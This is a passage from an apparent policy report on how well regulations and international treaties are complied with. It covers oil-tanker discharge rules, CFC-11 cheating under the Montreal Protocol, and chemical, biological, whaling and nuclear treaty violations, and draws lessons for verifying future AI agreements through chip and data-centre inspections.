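Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped parents from coming late, and they don't claim that fines usually backfire. In the gamble model, p, the chance of being caught, was close to 1 because a teacher was there when the parent arrived, but the extra time was worth more to parents than the fine. A regulator who fines a company $1 million for something that earns it $10 million may be making the same mistake, and may also be showing other companies how little the violation costs.

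### Checking the ship instead of the voyage

The best-known comparison involving firms concerns oil tankers. After delivering its cargo, a tanker needs extra weight, called ballast, to stay stable on the way back. Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995) explains that tankers used to fill some of their empty cargo tanks with seawater and wash out the rest. The water mixed with the oil still clinging to the tanks, and captains pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching port. Only about 0.4% of the cargo clings to the tanks, but for an average tanker that came to 400 tons of oil per voyage.

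From the 1950s, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. From the 1970s, they also required many tankers to carry equipment that reduces the amount of oily water, such as separate ballast tanks that never hold oil. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found far higher compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. Owners had strong financial reasons to break both rules, since separate tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell attributes the difference to how the rules worked.

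To punish an illegal discharge, the authorities had to succeed at every one of these steps:

1. Someone had to spot the oil, often far from land and possibly at night.
2. Investigators had to link it to one ship among all those that had passed.
3. They had to prove that the ship had exceeded the limit, which was hard to measure after the fact.
4. For discharges on the high seas, the country where the owner had registered the ship usually had to prosecute, even though the oil was polluting someone else's coast.

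Suppose, for illustration, that observers spot one discharge in five, investigators can identify the ship and prove the case half the time, and the ship's home country punishes one proven case in five. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 2% chance of punishment. By the formula for tax evasion, the fine would have to be 49 times the captain's gain to make the discharge unprofitable.

The equipment rule worked differently at each stage. The owner had to decide whether to comply when ordering the ship, and had to involve a shipyard. Classification societies, the private firms that survey ships for owners, insurers and governments, inspected the ship and certified it only if it had the equipment. A ship without the right certificates was hard to insure or sell. Later, inspectors in any port could check the papers and look at the tanks. They didn't need to catch anyone in the act, because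 the tanks were a permanent part of the ship. The port's government could also detain the ship without waiting for the country of registration to act, and each day in detention cost the owner money.

An owner who wanted to cheat therefore needed help from several firms with little to gain, and would still have had a tanker that was hard to use. In a companion article, Mitchell describes such rules as coercing compliance by preventing most violations. The discharge limits, by contrast, left captains able to break the law and relied on punishing them later.

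Mitchell compared only two rules, and they differed in who had to act, what inspectors could see and who could punish, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Politics may also have helped. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership on the issue passed from Britain to the United States, which had more power and cared more about the result. A ship can also carry equipment that its crew doesn't use. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to plead guilty and pay $40 million after a crew used a "magic pipe" to bypass their ship's oil-filtering equipment. Separate ballast tanks are harder to defeat because they keep oil out of the ballast without any action by the crew.

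### Deterrence and legitimacy

Evidence on crime suggests that, contrary to the gamble model, a regulator can't make up for a low chance of detection by raising the fine. In a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of being caught deters people much more consistently than the severity of the punishment. Putting more police where crime is concentrated tends to reduce it, while making long prison sentences even longer does little. One likely reason is that people who don't expect to be caught have no reason to think about the sentence. Many also don't know what the sentence is, or don't care much about what may happen to them in ten years.

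The day-care fines show that certainty of punishment isn't enough to deter people when the penalty is trivial. Nagin's evidence also comes mostly from street crime. A company with lawyers and accountants may weigh a large but unlikely fine more carefully than a burglar weighs a long sentence, so severity could matter more for firms.

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues instead that people obey the law largely because they consider the authorities legitimate, meaning entitled to make rules, and that they judge this mainly by whether the authorities treat people fairly. For his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they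 thought they were to be caught.

Tyler relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and the correlation he found doesn't prove that legitimacy caused compliance, since law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. In the 1990s, Minnesota's tax agency sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters appealing to their conscience. Researchers found that these letters, unlike the Danish ones about audits, had little or no effect on compliance. But a single letter is a weak test of attitudes that people form over many years.

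Deterrence explains changes in behavior well. Danish taxpayers and UN diplomats soon acted differently when the chance of being caught or the penalty rose. But deterrence can't explain why Norwegian diplomats behaved so well when there was no penalty. Norms explain that better, although the Norwegians may have parked legally out of habit, without having any view of New York's authority. Legitimacy also makes enforcement cheaper, because inspectors can concentrate on a few suspects if most people would comply anyway.

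### What a rule-maker can design in

A legislature can't make a population as law-abiding as Norwegians are about parking. It can treat people fairly and explain its rules, but any gain in legitimacy is likely to come slowly. It has much more control over who holds the relevant information, where checks take place and who can impose a penalty.

A regulation can require reports from someone who gains little by lying, such as an employer reporting wages. It can place checks where the regulated party already has to go, such as a port or the office that issues number plates. It can give the power to punish to a government that the violation harms. Where the technology allows, it can require equipment that makes violations difficult. Proposals to verify AI agreements by inspecting chips follow the same reasoning, because data centres are easier to find than code. A regulation can also set the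 penalty higher than the gain from breaking the rule, or have no penalty until it can set one that high.

These methods can bring compliance very close to 100%. In Denmark, for example, the evasion rate on income reported by third parties was 0.3%. The methods work less well when the regulated party can study the check and design around it, which firms are better equipped to do than individuals. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognize an emissions test and run the engine more cleanly during the test.

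## Treaties that nearly every state kept, and the violations that were found

Governments that sign a treaty usually help to write it, choose how much inspection to accept and keep the right to leave. No higher authority can fine them as a regulator fines a carmaker. Even so, nearly every member of the treaties on ozone, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons has kept its main promise, as far as anyone knows. A few members broke theirs on a very large scale, and one of the biggest whaling fleets cheated for decades.

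### The Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam once contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires each country to cut its production and consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals on a fixed schedule. The limit for CFCs reached zero in 1996 in rich countries and in 2010 in developing ones, apart from a few exempt uses such as asthma inhalers. The protocol has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, so no manufacturer of these chemicals can escape the rule by moving to a country that never joined.

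The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors. Governments report their own figures each year and calculate consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The parties agreed not to trade the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members pay for poorer ones to switch to substitutes. According to the United Nations, the parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

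Some governments broke the rules openly. Russia admitted missing the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Foreign donors then paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000.

The most serious hidden violation involved CFC-11, a gas for making foam. Chemists can check governments' reports on it against the air itself, because CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere and spreads around the whole planet. If B is the amount in the atmosphere and τ is the average lifetime of the gas, a year's emissions are

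E = (change in B over the year) + B/τ.

The atmosphere holds about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and loses about a fiftieth of that, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 60,000. Some emissions are legal because old foam leaks for decades, but those leaks should decline as the foam ages.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 levels in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 25%, although governments were reporting almost no production. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the polluted air using weather models and measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017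 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, partly because few monitoring stations are close enough to other industrial regions. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

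China then raided factories and tightened its controls. Two studies in 2021 found that emissions from eastern China had returned to about their earlier level, and that global emissions had fallen from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019. The violation went unnoticed for about five years and largely ended within two years of its exposure. CFC-11 emissions peaked at around 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so the unexplained rise was about 4% of the peak. The rise probably delayed the recovery of the ozone layer slightly.

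No public evidence shows that the Chinese government ordered the production. But the protocol limits a country's total output, so secret factories can put a country in breach even if its government is trying to comply.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 members to make, hold or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declarations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, notes that the OPCW can send inspectors to any member state. One member can also demand a short-notice "challenge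 inspection" of another, but none ever has.

Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, and OPCW inspectors verified that all of them were destroyed. Compliance with the duty to destroy declared stockpiles therefore reached 100%, but this figure excludes anything a government did not declare.

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 but hid a stock of shells filled with mustard agent. A new government revealed it in 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Within months, Syrian helicopters were dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint team from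 the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. The OPCW's own investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for at least five other attacks.

The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and Russia protected Syria with its veto in the UN Security Council. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors in. The OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical programme, several times as many as Assad had declared. People knew about the attacks within hours, but the full extent of the hidden programme was still unclear 12 years after Syria joined the treaty.

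Russia finished destroying its declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. The OPCW confirmed which chemical it was, and Britain blamed the Russian state. A British woman later died after handling a discarded bottle that had held the nerve agent. In 2020 OPCW laboratories also found a Novichok-type agent in blood from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They have since tested samples from the front line in Ukraine and identified CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a weapon. The OPCW hasn't said who used it. The United States in 2024, and Dutch and German intelligence agencies in 2025, accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World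 War, in Ukraine. Russia denies all these accusations.

Despite these violations, the convention has removed most of the world's known chemical arsenals. But the violations show that even a small remnant of a stockpile can be enough for a massacre or an assassination.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has nearly 190 members but no body to inspect them. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now.

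The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, and around the time it signed, it was building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. The programme's scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. By some estimates, the whole programme employed as many as 60,000 people.

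The programme's worst known accident nearly exposed it. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official story plausible. Outsiders could not collect evidence in the city for 13 years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team there and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 they reported in *Science* that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that farm animals had died further along the same line.

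Defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues point out. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik described it after defecting to Britain in 1989, and Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy head of Biopreparat, followed him to the West in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year to the violation, which had lasted about 17 years. South Africa, a party to the treaty since 1975, also ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s.

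Negotiators spent the late 1990s on an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues cite American concerns about proprietary information as a reason. The US State Department says that Russia and North Korea still have offensive biological weapons programmes. Both countries deny it, and the treaty has no inspectors who could check.

In 1985 the treaty had more than 100 members and perhaps two violators, which would be a compliance rate of about 98%. But one of the two was the Soviet Union, a superpower that was preparing smallpox for use against cities. As far as anyone knows, it never used these weapons in war, but little of the credit for that can go to the treaty, which had failed to stop it from making them.

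### Whaling limits

In 1946 the main whaling nations agreed to a convention under which a commission sets catch limits and protects the rarest species. By the late 1950s only Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the Soviet Union were sending factory ships to the Antarctic. Each government put inspectors on its own ships and reported its own catch, so the Soviet inspectors worked for the government that was breaking the rules.

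Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimated in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014) that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales after the Second World War and left about 179,000 of them out of their reports. In the Southern Hemisphere, the Soviet Union reported killing about 2,700 humpbacks but killed more than 48,000, roughly 25,000 of them in two seasons from 1959 to 1961. Whaling stations on the coasts of eastern Australia and New Zealand soon ran out of humpbacks and closed, and their operators did not know why the animals had disappeared.

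The Soviet economy had little need for so many whales. Planners set production targets for the fleet, crews earned bonuses for exceeding them, and the next year's target was often higher. Ships sometimes stripped off the blubber and threw away the rest.

Biologists aboard the ships recorded the true catches, which the authorities kept secret. Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who had become an adviser to Yeltsin, revealed the fraud in 1993, about 45 years after it began. He and former fleet scientists then rebuilt the record from surviving reports, including some that a scientist had kept at home instead of destroying. This let them compare the true catch of each species with what the Soviet Union had reported to the commission.

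Most of the illegal catch ended after 1972, when whaling nations began to put observers on one another's ships. The commission had discussed such a scheme since the 1950s, and illegal whaling continued during the delay.

The convention failed to protect whales partly because of secret catches, but also because the legal quotas were far too high for most of this period. Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century, and the unreported Soviet catch was about 6% of that. For some populations, though, the fraud mattered more than the quotas. Humpbacks off eastern Australia fell to a few hundred and have since recovered to tens of thousands. In the North Pacific, Soviet ships killed several hundred right whales in the 1960s, when the species was already rare and under full protection. Scientists think only about 30 remain in its eastern population.

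### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons. These five states promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built them, and North Korea built them after leaving.

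Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, a system of checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The checks concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining material suitable for a bomb is the hardest step in making one, and because both metals are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them easier to track (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

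The system works as follows:

1. The state declares all the nuclear material on its territory and where it is.
2. The operator of each site keeps accounts, as a bank does for money.
3. IAEA inspectors measure the material, check the layout of the building and compare the results with the accounts. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. The agency looks for undeclared sites, using its own information and tips from national intelligence services, and asks to inspect any that look suspicious.

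The central calculation for each site is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a store starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should hold 550 kg. If inspectors find 540 kg, they have to explain the missing 10 kg. Small differences are normal because no measurement is exact. But at a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% could hide a loss of 80 kg, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for a bomb. This is why inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

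Accounting can reveal theft from a declared site, but not the existence of a site that the government never mentioned. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre and found its declared uranium in place, while Iraqi scientists were secretly working on enrichment, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and that this led governments to strengthen the system greatly. The resulting Additional Protocol is an optional agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places.

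According to the IAEA, 182 states had full safeguards agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The agency reached its strongest finding, that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, for 75 states, only about 40% of those with full agreements. For another 61, it could vouch only for declared material. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the number with the strongest finding was still 75 a year later. Most states without the strongest finding have little or no nuclear industry, and its absence is no sign that they are cheating.

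Baker studied how often verification failed in three kinds of nuclear agreement: the NPT and similar treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. He found no known major failures by the strongest widely used verification system for each kind of agreement, which for the NPT means full safeguards plus the Additional Protocol. Those systems detected the few serious violations states are known to have attempted. Weaker, earlier safeguards repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites, although in each case the programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

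This record is encouraging, but it depends partly on which states accepted the stronger checks. North Korea and Assad's Syria never adopted the Additional Protocol, and Iran applied it for only a few years and never ratified it. A government that plans to cheat has a strong reason to refuse stricter inspections, so the clean record comes mainly from states that weren't cheating.

The IAEA's governing board has formally found six NPT members in breach of their safeguards agreements.

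| State | Joined | What it hid | What exposed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | A bomb programme | Inspections after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Romania | 1970 | The separation of a tiny amount of plutonium | A new government after the 1989 revolution | The work had already ended |
| North Korea | 1985 | Plutonium production | IAEA laboratory analysis in 1992 | It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
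| Libya | 1975 | Enrichment equipment and a bomb design | Western intelligence and secret talks in 2003 | It gave up the programme |
| Iran | 1970 | Enrichment and other nuclear work | An exiled opposition group in 2002 | The dispute continues |
| Syria | 1969 | A reactor | Foreign intelligence, before Israel bombed it in 2007 | It never rebuilt the reactor |

The six violators were about 3% of the roughly 186 members without the right to nuclear weapons. Only North Korea went on to build a bomb. It was also the only one of the six that IAEA inspectors caught through ordinary safeguards, since in Iraq they were using special powers that the Security Council had given them after the war. North Korea said that it had separated plutonium once, but within months of their first visit, inspectors found from laboratory samples that it had done so several times. Other governments then secured a freeze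 through negotiations, threats and payments, and North Korea tested its first weapon 14 years after the discovery. Detection had gained time, but nobody was willing to do what was needed to stop North Korea for good, which might have included going to war. The IAEA can't punish a violator itself. As Wasil and colleagues explain, it reports to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

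President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be one reason there are so few, but American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb may also be reasons. Researchers use statistical studies of many treaties to try to separate such causes.

### Iran in late 2026

Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in a 2015 agreement with six powers. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the limits at first but abandoned them as the sanctions tightened. By June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and weapons-grade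 uranium is about 90%. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg as enough for a weapon, so further enrichment could yield material for about ten bombs.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an IAEA report published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. A second war began in February 2026.

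In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto any Security Council action, voted against. Inspectors visited one Iranian site that month, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. On 13 November the agency concluded that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

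This doesn't mean that Iran has diverted any. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium is still at one site. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he saw no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen, as JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) points out.

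Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is to blame for the lost monitoring. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency argues that holding Iran responsible means blaming the victim of the attacks. Iran says that inspections can't resume while the United States threatens it. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors have long been ready to return and that no technical obstacle prevents it, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The European Union also argues that Iran has no right to suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran has a point, since the bombing drove the inspectors out, but the bombing can't excuse Iran's earlier failure to explain the uranium traces.

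Iran could end the legal dispute by leaving the treaty, which allows any member to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported in October that Iran was still a member and that its parliament planned to consider withdrawal. On 23 November a senior member of parliament said withdrawal bills were ready but the country's leaders would have to decide, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). If Iran left and then built a bomb, the treaty would have failed to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons, even if every remaining member complied.

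### Which violations were survivable

A violation is survivable, for this comparison, if the treaty could still achieve most of its purpose afterwards.

| Treaty | Whom it binds | How others check | Largest known violation | How long it stayed hidden | Was it survivable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 198 parties | Governments' reports and independent air measurements | New CFC-11 production, much of it in eastern China | About 5 years | Yes, with a slight delay to ozone recovery |
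| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 states | Declarations and inspections | Syria's hidden programme and repeated attacks | Hours for the attacks, more than 11 years for the full programme | Yes for the treaty, but many people died |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 states | No inspections | The Soviet weapons programme | About 17 years | Only because nobody used the weapons in war |
| Whaling convention | Member states, five with Antarctic fleets in the late 1950s | National inspectors, then foreign observers from 1972 | About 179,000 unreported Soviet catches | About 45 years | Yes for some humpbacks, perhaps not for eastern North Pacific right whales |
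| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190 states, five of which may keep nuclear weapons | Declarations, material accounting and inspections | North Korea's bomb programme | A few years, until 1992 | Not in North Korea, but most other states still have no bomb |

The CFC-11 violation was survivable mainly because the damage was proportional to the amount of gas released. A few factories could do only limited harm, and the ozone layer resumed its recovery once they stopped. Whale populations can also recover from some illegal hunting, but a population that falls below a certain size may never grow back, so the same number of illegal kills can do much more harm to one species than to another.

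The important threshold for nuclear weapons is the first usable bomb. Iraq, Libya and Syria all seriously violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but other states ended their programmes before any of them had a usable bomb. Once North Korea had one, attacking the country became far more dangerous, and two decades of sanctions have failed to make it disarm. The treaty still restrains other countries despite its failure in North Korea.

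The Soviet biological programme is harder to classify. The violation was complete, in that the Soviet Union had the forbidden weapons and the means to use them, and no inspector could have stopped it. If Soviet leaders had released smallpox in a war, it could have spread to countries that had kept the treaty.

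## What surveys of many treaties and restrained technologies show

Treaties usually become famous for being triumphs or scandals, so the well-known ones on ozone, weapons and whaling may not be typical. Researchers have tried to get a fairer picture by collecting as many cases as they can, but these collections are still selective. Governments choose which treaties to sign, researchers can evaluate only treaties with usable data, and a technology that nobody built may leave hardly any record.

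### What treaties achieve on average

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to gather every study that had measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, Steven Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 of the evaluations gave enough detail for the team to combine their results.

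Treaties on trade and finance generally had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no measurable effect on average. This doesn't prove that these treaties do nothing, because many of them may simply lack rigorous studies, as Poirier and Hoffman accept in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers. They also put the number of treaties worldwide at more than 250,000, so the evaluations can cover only a tiny fraction.

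The method may also favour trade treaties. The studies measured things as different as migration and child labour, so the team made them comparable by converting each result to a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate.

A larger sample raises Z even when the effect is no bigger, because the standard error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size. A study of child labour in 150 countries has 150 observations a year, while a study of trade among the same countries can use all 11,175 pairs. The trade study has about 75 times as many observations, so an equally strong effect would produce a Z more than eight times as high if each observation were equally informative. Some of the trade treaties' advantage may therefore come from having more data.

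The treaty with the worst results was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman link it to worse human rights practices and more child labour, and suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit. According to *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child mortality and vaccination, some governments ratify human rights treaties without intending to keep them, but estimates of these treaties' effects vary with the method. This treaty is especially hard to evaluate because every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified it, most of them within a few years. Researchers therefore have almost no countries outside the treaty to compare with those inside, so the link to worse outcomes is weak evidence that the treaty caused them.

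Hoffman and colleagues found that, outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, had larger effects. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The team decided to compare treaties by policy area and enforcement mechanism before seeing the results, and set out this plan in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

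But governments that intend to comply are probably the most willing to accept penalties, as they were with the Additional Protocol's stricter inspections, so treaties with penalties might have done better even without the penalties. The average result for oversight may also combine a committee that reads governments' reports with an inspectorate that measures plutonium, and the nuclear record suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

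### Whether high compliance means much

Henkin's claim that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations is about compliance, while the synthesis measured effects, so both could be right. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) note that Henkin's claim is often repeated without evidence, and they doubt that anyone could supply it. They ask how a researcher would weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

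The Chayeses still think it reasonable to assume that states tend to comply. Following a settled rule saves officials from having to weigh its pros and cons again. Government departments run on standing procedures, so an official who proposes a violation has to persuade colleagues who want to follow the rule. Governments can also refuse to sign a treaty that doesn't suit them. The Chayeses think states often fall short without deciding to cheat, because the wording is vague or they lack the means to comply. For this reason, the Chayeses prefer clearer rules, openness and technical help to sanctions.

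Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only mean that treaties are easy to comply with. They compare states to school orchestras that rehearse less after a budget cut and switch to simpler pieces. A listener who only counts wrong notes might conclude that rehearsals don't matter. The listener also needs to know how hard the music is. Downs and colleagues call the equivalent for treaties the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

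Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, they argue, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that cheating brings a government a one-off gain G, and that the other side responds by suspending the treaty for T years, which costs the cheat L a year. If the government values each year's benefits at 95% of the previous year's, cheating doesn't pay as long as

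G ≤ L × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^T).

A two-year suspension can deter a violation worth up to about 1.85 times the treaty's yearly benefit, and a permanent one can deter a violation worth up to 19 times that benefit. In an example where two countries start with tariffs of 100%, Downs and colleagues calculate that a two-period suspension can protect a 5% tariff cut, but that no suspension can protect a cut of more than about 37%.

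The surveys find many shallow agreements, which require little change in behavior. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number, and the second would have let total warheads rise by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more and was violated more. The United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. In the 1990s, governments deepened their trade commitments and made retaliation against violators nearly automatic.

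Some agreements don't fit this pattern. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate-range missile treaty of 1987 and the strategic arms treaty of 1991 required deep cuts without providing for enforcement, but they suggest that the cuts look deep only by comparison with a Soviet system that was about to disappear. They call the Montreal Protocol shallow because most of the reductions in CFCs came before ratification. That description is more plausible for the original treaty of 1987, which required a 50% cut, than for the complete phase-out that followed, since by the 2010s some Chinese foam makers clearly had a financial reason to cheat.

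The synthesis supports Downs and colleagues on enforcement. If the Chayeses were right about remedies, transparency should have helped more than sanctions, but Hoffman's team found the reverse. The evidence on trade is less clear. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, a co-author of the synthesis, says that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. But a country can usually respond to a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty contains no formal penalty.

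The synthesis also found the largest effects when researchers measured from the date of signing, smaller ones from ratification, and none from the date a treaty took legal force. The Chayeses could read this as evidence that negotiating changes what governments want, while Downs and colleagues could argue that governments sign when they are already changing their behavior.

If most treaties have required little, a good record of keeping them doesn't show that states would keep one that required them to give up a kind of AI they badly wanted. The record also doesn't show that states would break such a treaty, because governments have seldom tried treaties that combine demanding requirements with strong enforcement outside trade and European integration.

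### How arms control treaties arrange inspections

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control treaty provisions for checking compliance, such as a right to visit a factory. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used it in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The database can show which kinds of inspection governments accepted, but not which kinds detected violations.

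In treaties between two states, 95% of the verification mechanisms involve the two countries inspecting each other. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. In treaties among many states, 47.4% of the mechanisms use inspectors from an international body, compared with 4.9% in two-party treaties. These international inspectors also use cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight or nine times as often.

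Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that an AI treaty among many states would need its own inspectorate. They propose continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, with visits to data centres when something looks wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. They propose these automatic inspections because states don't use the challenge inspections available under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

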